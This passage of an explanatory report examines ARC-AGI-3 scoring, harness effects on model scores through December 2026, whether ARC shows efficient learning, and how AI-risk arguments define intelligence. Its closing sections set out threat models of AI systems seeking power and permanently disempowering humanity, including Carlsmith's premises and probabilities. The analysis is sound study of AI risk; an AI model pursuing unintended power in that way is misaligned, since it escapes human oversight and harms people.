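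The move count also combines the moves spent learning a level's rules with the moves needed to complete it. Suppose a level takes at least 40 moves even for a player who already knows the rules. If the human standard is 50 and a model takes 60, the model spent twice as many moves as the human on exploration and mistakes (20 versus 10) but still scores 69%. A model that plans routes flawlessly may also use fewer moves than a person without having understood the game any sooner.

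### Which humans set the standard

The human standard has changed since the launch. It was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported in March 2026. On 14 April, ARC Prize announced in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* that it had replaced the second-best player with the median player on each level. It had found a level where an unlucky early choice could put the lowest number of moves out of reach, so the old standard partly measured luck. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

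According to the revised *ARC-AGI-3* paper, dated 20 April, the foundation ranks everyone who finished a level by number of moves and uses the middle person's count as the standard. If an even number of people finished, it uses the higher of the middle two counts, so with four finishers the standard is the third-lowest. The comparison with humans that the foundation published in September 2026 also uses the median of those who finished.

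The foundation says the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. Among the models it had tested at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, overtaking Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rose from 0.37% to 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier standard wouldn't lower a score, so something else about the tests or the rounding must have changed. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better.

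The median player is also stronger than the median of everyone who tried, because people who gave up on a level don't count. If four out of ten people finish a level, the third-fastest of the four sets the standard, and that person did better than seven of the ten.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that, of the roughly ten people who tried each game, at least two finished every level. The foundation dropped games that did not meet this standard. The players were members of the public in San Francisco, 458 by one of the foundation's counts and 486 by another. Players finished the game in 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts that ARC Prize lists for the 25 public games. In one game, 2 of 14 players succeeded. Most people would presumably do worse on the secret games, which are harder.

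The selection process makes this more likely. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is about a one in four chance that at least two out of ten testers will finish it. The foundation kept 135 of the 414 candidate games it tested, so some very hard ones may have got through. Every game can be solved by some people, but an AI system that finishes all of them has done much better than a typical person would.

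### From below 1% to 30%

The first models scored almost nothing. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Kamradt (1 May 2026) reviewed 160 recorded games and reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Much simpler programs had done better on an early version of the test. In a summer 2025 contest, a small neural network scored 12.58% on three secret games. It learned to predict which actions would change the screen and tried as many actions as it could in the hope of finding a winning combination.

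Progress then came quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in mid-2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

Some systems already had much higher scores, but those came from the public games. The ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where anyone can post a result, lists several systems at 99% or 100% that month. These systems use a language model with a harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information it can keep between moves.

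The foundation had warned that such scores are poor evidence of general ability, because a harness can contain its developers' own understanding of the games. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one new game, but on another new game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

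OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, more than doubled the best verified score. The foundation tested it with two harnesses, and the results differed so much that the choice of harness became the main point of dispute.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but only what the model writes in its notes carries over to later turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory.

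According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Both scores are on the 55 secret games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, and each is the best result from six settings that control how much the model reasons.

With the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extended reasoning. This suggests that Astra scored lower with the Standard harness mainly because it did not retain its earlier conclusions, not because it reasoned too little on each move.

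Constantin (2026) reports that the foundation revised five of its metrics after the launch, and credits the harness with the higher result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. That headline goes too far, because the Provider Adapter contains no advice about the games and lets Astra keep its own earlier thoughts, as human players do. The Standard result is the right one for comparing companies, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions. But 99.9% may be the fairer number for comparing Astra with people.

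With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6% and used fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. The foundation concluded that Astra had surpassed humans by this measure.

The foundation had predicted that AI systems might learn to finish the games but would still need much more exploration than people. Instead, it found that the best models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

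Astra was efficient in moves but expensive to run. The best Standard run cost about $26,000 and the best Provider Adapter run about $19,000, or roughly $475 and $340 a game. Human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's formula does not account for this difference. More reasoning usually made a run cheaper. With the Standard harness, the run without extended reasoning cost almost $50,000, perhaps because a model that thinks less before each move needs more moves.

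Despite these results, the foundation did not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove this ability. The games have fixed rules, predictable effects and a definite end, while much of what people learn to do lacks all three. The foundation described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalization and a step change in what the best models can do.

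This refusal is consistent with the foundation's earlier statements, so it hasn't moved the goalposts here. But Astra now beats people on the foundation's own measure of learning efficiency, and the foundation has no test that shows what Astra still lacks. Whether Astra beat people by learning efficiently or by bringing more prior knowledge to the games is a separate question.

### Scores up to December 2026

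The foundation announced its 2026 contest results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology news site Paktechstan, gives newer scores for commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Standard harness, at 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a wider gap between harnesses than GPT-6.2 Astra, scoring 97.5% with the Provider Adapter and 49.8% with the Standard harness.

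In the contest, where entries have to run offline, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. Nobody claimed that track's $700,000 grand prize.

The table uses the scores as the foundation first reported them, except that the March 2026 figure follows its revised scoring.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% |
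| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Language models without step-by-step reasoning | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
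| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Tufa Labs, contest winner | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Standard harness | 81.2% |
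| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Standard harness | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Provider Adapter | 100% |

AI systems took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in less than six months, partly because the harness changed. On the Standard harness alone, the best score rose from 62.7% in September to 81.2% in December.

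The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4 and, according to Faisal, hopes to release it in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks will require inventing new ideas, not only using known ones. In September, the foundation also said it was looking into how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own abilities.

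## Do high ARC scores show that AI systems learn efficiently?

High ARC scores show efficient learning only in a limited sense. A system that scores well can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, or an unfamiliar game in a few moves. But ARC doesn't measure what the system was trained on before the test, so a high score can reflect efficient learning, a lot of earlier practice, or both.

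### What the tests leave out

Chollet's formula divides by priors plus experience, but ARC scores do not. The grid puzzles limit the number of examples and ARC-AGI-3 counts moves, but neither measures what a system already knew. Researchers often apply Chollet's terms only to the test itself. For example, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a benchmark built on ARC-AGI-1, treats a puzzle's few examples as the experience and its rule as the skill, and does not count the model's training.

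Chollet tried to control for priors by choosing puzzles that need only core knowledge. That works if test-takers have no other knowledge that helps, but training on a million coloured-grid puzzles gives a model a lot of it.

Large language models also train on far more words than a child hears, roughly trillions compared with tens of millions by the age of ten. A model trained on 10 trillion words gets 200,000 times as many as a child who hears 50 million.

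The child's advantage in efficiency, as Chollet defines it, could be far smaller than 200,000 to one, and nobody knows how to calculate it. His formula counts only information that bears on the task, and most of what a language model reads has nothing to do with coloured grids. A word count also omits the years a child spends looking at things and handling them, which teach the child how objects move and fit inside one another.

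### Evidence that training bought the scores

When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These match the numbers that ARC's data files use for colours, even though the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor any colours. The model's training evidently included a good deal of ARC data. Chollet and his co-authors believe this helps models solve the puzzles, but they can't say by how much, or whether developers did it on purpose.

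Training on the public puzzles is legitimate, because the foundation publishes them partly so that systems can learn the format. According to *PotARCin*, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on them. But the people who tried ARC-AGI-2 for the foundation had no such practice, so comparing AI systems with them is uneven.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) comes from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, as does *PotARCin*. The researchers replaced the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle logically the same. GPT-5.2 then scored substantially lower on public puzzles from both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suspect that training on ARC had tied the model's skill to the usual digits.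 The test was preliminary, with two runs on each set, and language models may find rows of punctuation harder to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. Still, a system that has learned a rule about shapes should lose little when the labels change.

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a blog post by the developer of a small ARC model, argues that if learning to reason had made models good at abstract rules in general, the ones that did well on ARC-AGI-1 should have done well on ARC-AGI-2 immediately. Instead, their scores started near the bottom and climbed, which the developer thinks is probably because companies trained them on synthetic puzzles. The early drop is weak evidence for this, though, because any solver should score lower on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about ten times as long.

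### The Duke University harness

Developers can also put their own knowledge into a harness. Before ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation had outside researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. The Duke University team's harness let a model write Python code to search its record of past moves and screens instead of keeping the whole record in its context. With this harness, the model solved the three original games in about as many moves as people need.

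The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one new game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that a harness's success on games its designers know doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

The example doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because neither game was among the three the designers worked with. The contrast is a good reason to distrust a high score on a handful of games, but it is weaker evidence that the 97.1% came from the designers' knowledge of the game. The result also suggests that Opus 4.6 could learn more than its 0% score indicated, once it had a way to consult its own records.

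Later systems suggest that this kind of help can work beyond particular games. ARC Prize describes the leading contest entry of June 2026, by Tufa Labs, as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python, much as in the Duke harness. Contest entries are tested on secret games, so the method carries over to some extent. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect score with a minimal harness that software developers use for everyday work. Strands Agents measured that score itself, presumably on the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others secret.

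### Evidence that the systems earned them

GPT-6 Astra beat the human standard on nearly all levels of the secret games. It could not have memorized solutions, because nobody outside the foundation has seen the games, and random play almost never succeeds. It must therefore have worked out a lot from a small number of observations.

Astra kept notes on the rules as it played, while other agents turn their guesses about a game into a working program. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that writes such a program, simplifies it from time to time and checks that it reproduces past moves exactly. A program that passes this check is a stronger sign of understanding than a high score, because it commits the agent to a rule that the next move could refute. But Rodionov notes that his first agent's results didn't show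 which of the three steps was responsible for its performance, so an agent might write a correct model of a game and still succeed for some other reason.

Even though the test games are secret, a developer could invent thousands of similar games with hidden rules and train a model on them. The model would still have to learn each new game, but its training would help it look for the right sort of rule. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to discount it, but it can't see how a company trained its model. The human players had relevant experience too, since many of them had presumably played video games for years.

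### Do models find the intended rules?

A model can produce the right grid without learning the intended rule. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that this is hard to detect because ARC-type datasets supply correct answers but not the rules behind them.

Beger and colleagues in Mitchell's group therefore asked models to state the rule for each puzzle as well as solve it. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 fairly easy puzzles in ConceptARC, which cover 16 ideas such as "inside and outside", and compared the models' grids and rules with those of people from an earlier study. With moderate reasoning and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, against 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or fitted the examples only by accident. The share was about the same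 for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked for every example but failed on the test grid.

The difference between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were also unintended, an extreme assumption, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. The people also saw pictures, while the models received rows of digits, which make numerical shortcuts easier. When the models received pictures, their scores understated, rather than overstated, how often they found the intended rule. For example, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the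 puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructs people's solutions to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as short programs. Its results suggest that people, too, often miss the rule the designer intended and infer a simpler one.

*PotARCin* tests whether a model can use a rule in more than one way. Besides producing the usual grid, the model has to write the rule as a program, judge which of five pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the right grid for 63% to 89% of the public training puzzles. They passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new ones.

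Part of that drop is expected, because a model has to pass all five tests and can fail any one of them. Most of the models also ran with little reasoning, and there is no proper human comparison. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues solved it in the usual format, so nobody knows how many people would pass all five tests.

When a model had written a correct program for a public puzzle but got another test on that puzzle wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its program only 21% of the time. Mitchell's team concludes that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. But each test took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to work out the rule again. It may have found the right rule once and missed it the next time. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of those puzzles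 were the same in both runs. This inconsistency looks as much like unreliable learning as a failure to apply what the model had learned.

The strongest evidence that models form real abstractions comes from their internal representations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and examined how models represent them. Puzzles that involve the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, clustered together even when their rules were very different. They clustered much less clearly by human concepts like "inside and outside". So the models seem to have learned something general, but not quite what the puzzles' designers meant to test.

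The models apply the puzzles' rules unevenly. The best one, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right but solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten on only about 1%, so it apparently applies some rules much more reliably than others. Mondorf's team studied models that anyone can download, and the largest commercial models may do better.

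### Small models that learn only from ARC

Small networks trained only on puzzles show how little data ARC-AGI-1 can require. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports training one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card, using about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, but the score is self-reported and nobody has confirmed it on secret puzzles. The 67 cents covers all the training, whereas the prices on ARC's leaderboard leave out what companies spent on training their language models.

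Chollet and colleagues describe two similar systems. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million adjustable settings, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC has only 76,000 settings and learns each puzzle from scratch, using no other data. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle. The 67-cent model's score also fell to 20% when it had to learn each puzzle separately, so more than half of its original score depended on what it had learned from other puzzles.

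A system trained on few puzzles can still get a lot of practice. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) puts standard training for the Tiny Recursive Model at about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each, or about 576 million examples, nearly all of them repeats or variations. Under Chollet's definition, a repeat counts as experience only if the network has lost what it learned from that example before, so the figure overstates the model's experience. Even so, a person needs far less repetition. *arc tiny transformer models* lists a network with 50 million parameters that trained on about 3 billion tokens, or small pieces of puzzle data, and solved 9% of the public puzzles with one attempt at each. It reached 47.75% after extra training at test time and many attempts at altered versions of each puzzle.

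The designers also supply priors that the score does not account for. The 67-cent model receives each square's position in a form that reflects the grid's layout. When the developer gave it positions along a single line instead, its score fell from 44% to 24%.

These models can only solve grid puzzles, and not all of them. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 7.4% on the new puzzles in *ConceptARC at Scale*, even after training on puzzles from the same generator. A small model may well be a more efficient learner than a frontier model if the scope is ARC-AGI-1 alone, but it scores close to zero if the scope is everything people can learn, because it never acquires most of those skills.

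### Is pretraining like evolution or like experience?

Whether a frontier model learns efficiently depends on how we count pretraining, the long first stage in which the model processes most of its training text. One view is that pretraining resembles human evolution, which gave people brains that already knew some things and were good at learning others. A model's learning would then begin when it meets a new task, which is also the assumption behind ARC. The other view is that pretraining resembles a lifetime of reading, so it should count as experience.

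The formula adds priors and experience together, so whether we call pretraining a prior or experience matters less than whether we count it at all. To take an invented example, suppose a puzzle's shortest solution is 1,000 bits long and its examples supply 200 of them. A model already has 600 bits from pretraining, and a person has 300 from evolution and 300 from life before the test. If we count all of this, the denominator is 800 bits for both. If we leave out pretraining, the model's falls to 200, and a lower denominator means higher efficiency.

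| What we count | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Everything | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Everything except evolution | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The model and the person tie in the first two rows, but the person pulls ahead if we count pretraining and ignore evolution.

Whether the model's 600 bits count as priors or experience does affect generalization difficulty, which can't exceed 1 minus priors. If they are priors, the model's generalization difficulty is at most 0.4. If they are experience, the starting point is an untrained network and the 0.4 limit no longer applies, so the model could score higher. It would lose that advantage if its training had included so many ARC-like puzzles that little in the test was new.

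Pretraining is not exactly like either evolution or schooling. Evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome, which is less than a gigabyte and contains no ARC puzzles. Pretraining can store particular texts, including the puzzles, and in that respect it is much more like schooling. But a newborn starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while an untrained network starts with almost nothing, so it would be unfair to count everything the network learns but not what the newborn inherits.

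Pretraining probably gives a model both learning strategies and knowledge of the task. Chollet doesn't want to penalize people for their built-in learning strategies, so a fair test would penalize a model only for its knowledge of the task. Nobody can currently separate the two inside a neural network. Chollet and colleagues list a way of separating knowledge from reasoning among the new ideas that AI still needs.

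The scores show that the best finished models learn unfamiliar ARC games in about as few moves as people who solve them, or fewer. This doesn't mean that the whole process of making such a model is efficient, and the large amount of training data suggests that it isn't. The scores also don't show how much of the models' speed depends on practice with similar tasks. A developer could find out by training two copies of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and games and one without, and testing both on the secret games. Outsiders can't run that experiment on a commercial model, because only the company controls its training data.

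## What do AI risk arguments mean by intelligence?

Most of the best-known arguments for AI risk concern systems that achieve goals in many situations or outperform people, and some can be stated almost without the word "intelligence". None relies on intelligence in Chollet's sense, so a system that learns inefficiently could fit their premises if it became capable enough some other way. Substituting Chollet's definition usually leaves a gap in the argument, because a system can learn very efficiently without having learned anything dangerous.

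### Achieving goals in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is the most exact rival to Chollet's 2019 definition. Writers on AI risk often cite it, though the paper itself doesn't argue that AI is dangerous.

Legg and Hutter imagine an agent that chooses actions in an environment, which returns observations and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

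To get a single score, they add up the agent's performance in every possible environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, the same kind of complexity that Chollet writes as H. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

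Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits and weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the third would score about 0.078, 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score.

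Nobody can calculate this score either, because K is as uncomputable as H. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. The choice of programming language can also change which of two agents ranks higher, although Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple languages. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

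Chollet reads "achieve goals" in Legg and Hutter's definition as skill, and "a wide range of environments" as generality. If the agent doesn't know the environments in advance, it has to learn, so the definition already includes skill acquisition.

The two formulas differ most in how they treat knowledge. The quick learner, slow learner and preloaded system compared earlier all reach the same final skill. In a single environment that rewards skill from the first round, Legg and Hutter's measure would rank the preloaded system first because it performs well immediately, followed by the quick learner and then the slow learner. Chollet's formula ranks the quick learner first and the preloaded system last. For judging danger, Legg and Hutter's treatment of knowledge seems better, because a system that already has a dangerous skill is no less of a threat than one that can learn it.

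Learning speed affects Legg and Hutter's score, because an agent loses reward while it learns, but the loss can be small. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds, the first agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 rounds, the explorer is ahead, by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards matter.

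### Steering outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that AI could cause human extinction, proposed a different measure in 2008. His blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from the idea that a powerful intelligence steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. The measure is based on the fraction of possible outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent achieves its fourth favourite, that fraction is 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256. This is 8 bits of optimization power, since 256 is 2 to the power of 8.

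Yudkowsky didn't equate this number with intelligence, because rich people can also achieve unlikely goals, for example by paying clever people to pursue them. He instead divided optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into building the system, and called intelligence "efficient cross-domain optimization". By this standard, evolution has little intelligence even though it produced every living thing, because it needed so many generations.

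Yudkowsky's definition is the closest to Chollet's of those that writers on AI risk use. Dividing by earlier optimization, much like Chollet's term for priors, is meant to stop a system from getting credit for its designers' work. But the resources in Yudkowsky's definition can include time and computing power, which Chollet's formula leaves out.

Even under Yudkowsky's definition, the danger depends mainly on a system's optimization power, not its efficiency. Suppose two systems both achieve 100 bits of optimization, one using 10 units of resources and the other 1,000. The first is a hundred times as intelligent by this definition, but both have hit an equally small target. If that target is an outcome people were trying to prevent, the outcome is just as bad when the less efficient system causes it. Efficiency matters if resources are scarce, because the less efficient system may run out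 before it reaches the target.

Researchers had already disagreed about whether resources belong in a definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, lists Legg and Hutter's definition alongside one by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which requires the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter had considered this requirement and called it "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent. They accept efficiency as an important goal for AI research, but not as part of intelligence.

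Yudkowsky later put less emphasis on the word "intelligence". In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), he responded to an essay in which Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible. He wrote that he would now speak of "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further improvement.

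The same reply explains what he means by a more general system, using three ways of predicting a biased coin. The first always gives heads a 73% chance. Nothing can beat it on a coin that really has that bias, but it can't adapt to any other. The second is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far:

$$\Pr(\text{heads}) = \frac{M + 1}{M + N + 2}$$

Here M is the number of heads and N the number of tails. After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a 1 in 6 chance. Within a couple of hundred tosses it predicts the 73% coin almost as well as the fixed rule does, and it can also adapt to a 7% coin. The third predictor is a person, who can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. On that pattern, Laplace's rule could do no better than give heads a one in three chance on every toss.

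In Chollet's terms, the fixed rule has the answer built in as a prior, Laplace's rule learns it from experience, and the person can learn over a wider scope. In a 2017 essay, Chollet claimed that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because every intelligence is specialized for some problem. Yudkowsky replied that some problems are far broader than others, which is why people can walk on the Moon and an octopus can't. Chollet's 2019 paper describes degrees of generality over a stated range of tasks, so little disagreement remains on that point.

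In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. A driver predicts where traffic will be heavy and steers around it to get home. This account doesn't measure ability relative to the resources used to acquire it, because an accurate prediction is just as useful for steering if the system needed a million examples to learn to make it.

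The computer scientist Stuart Russell also defines intelligence by results. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he calls something intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. The last condition allows for bad luck. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a stranger gives you ten dollars every time you say yes, but will shoot you if you say yes in the thirteenth round. Saying yes is still the intelligent choice, because the first twelve rounds gave no warning. Russell worries that people will give a machine an objective that differs from what they want, much as King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. The better the machine is at achieving its objective, the worse the consequences.

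### Outperforming people

Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a system's performance with that of humans in virtually all domains of interest. It does not specify how the system came to perform so well. He distinguishes three forms. Speed superintelligence thinks as people do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much cleverer.

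Chollet's formula would not necessarily rate the first two above humans. A machine that learned the same way as a person, from the same information, but a thousand times faster would get the same score as a person, because the formula doesn't count time. A million copies of that machine, each learning a different profession, would be no more efficient than one. But a million fast machines running continuously could do a great deal that one person can't.

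Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, lists three properties of the systems that concern him instead of giving a general definition of intelligence. These systems have *advanced capability*, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They are capable of *agentic planning*, meaning they can make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning their plans account reasonably accurately for what they could gain by having power over people and the world.

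A system can have all three properties without being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, for example if it is very bad at poetry. Carlsmith's criteria also don't include how much training the system needed.

*Defending Alignment* restates and discusses an even simpler argument by Cappelen and colleagues, which has two premises. The first is that AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and the second is that if they become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. Both premises can be challenged, but not by redefining intelligence, because the term appears in neither.

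### Replacing intelligence with learning efficiency

A reader can use Chollet's definition to ask whether low skill-acquisition efficiency would make a warning about AI risk false or, separately, whether high efficiency would be enough to make it true.

Low efficiency usually doesn't make a warning about an AI system false because, as Chollet says, developers can also produce skill with data and built-in knowledge. High efficiency alone doesn't make a system dangerous, either. A machine that could learn any subject from a tenth of the information a person needs would be more intelligent than any human by Chollet's definition, but it would be harmless if nobody had taught it anything yet. An argument that it will become dangerous must also assume that it will get enough experience, time and access to turn its efficiency into power.

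| Definition or argument | What it needs | With Chollet's definition in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | High skill in many environments, with some credit for fast learning | Ranks systems differently, because built-in knowledge now counts against them |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Power over outcomes, relative to the resources used | Goes through if the system also has plenty of resources |
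| Bostrom | A mixture: high skill almost everywhere, including fast learning where a domain is new | Needs a premise about access to experience, and fails for systems that surpass people only in speed or numbers |
| Russell | Power to achieve an objective | Needs a premise that the system has learned how to achieve it |
| Carlsmith | High skill at tasks that confer power, plus planning and strategic awareness | Needs a premise that the system acquires those skills |
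| Yudkowsky and Soares | A mixture: skill at prediction and power over outcomes | Needs a premise that fast learning leads to superhuman prediction and steering |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Power over outcomes | Goes through unchanged, because it doesn't mention intelligence |

The extra premise is plausible, because a company that built an unusually efficient learner would want to teach it skills people will pay for, and many of those skills also confer power. But with this premise, the argument depends on the skills a system has, and efficient learning is just one way of getting them.

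### Carlsmith's argument, premise by premise

Carlsmith's argument is the best one to work through in full, because he states each premise separately and estimates its probability, assuming the earlier premises are true. In his 2021 version, the premises cover the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build systems with all three properties (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
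3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with a very large impact, such as a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity (40%).
6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95%).

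Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Suppose researchers found a reliable way to apply Chollet's definition and used it to show that AI systems will learn far less efficiently than people until 2070. How much of the argument would still hold?

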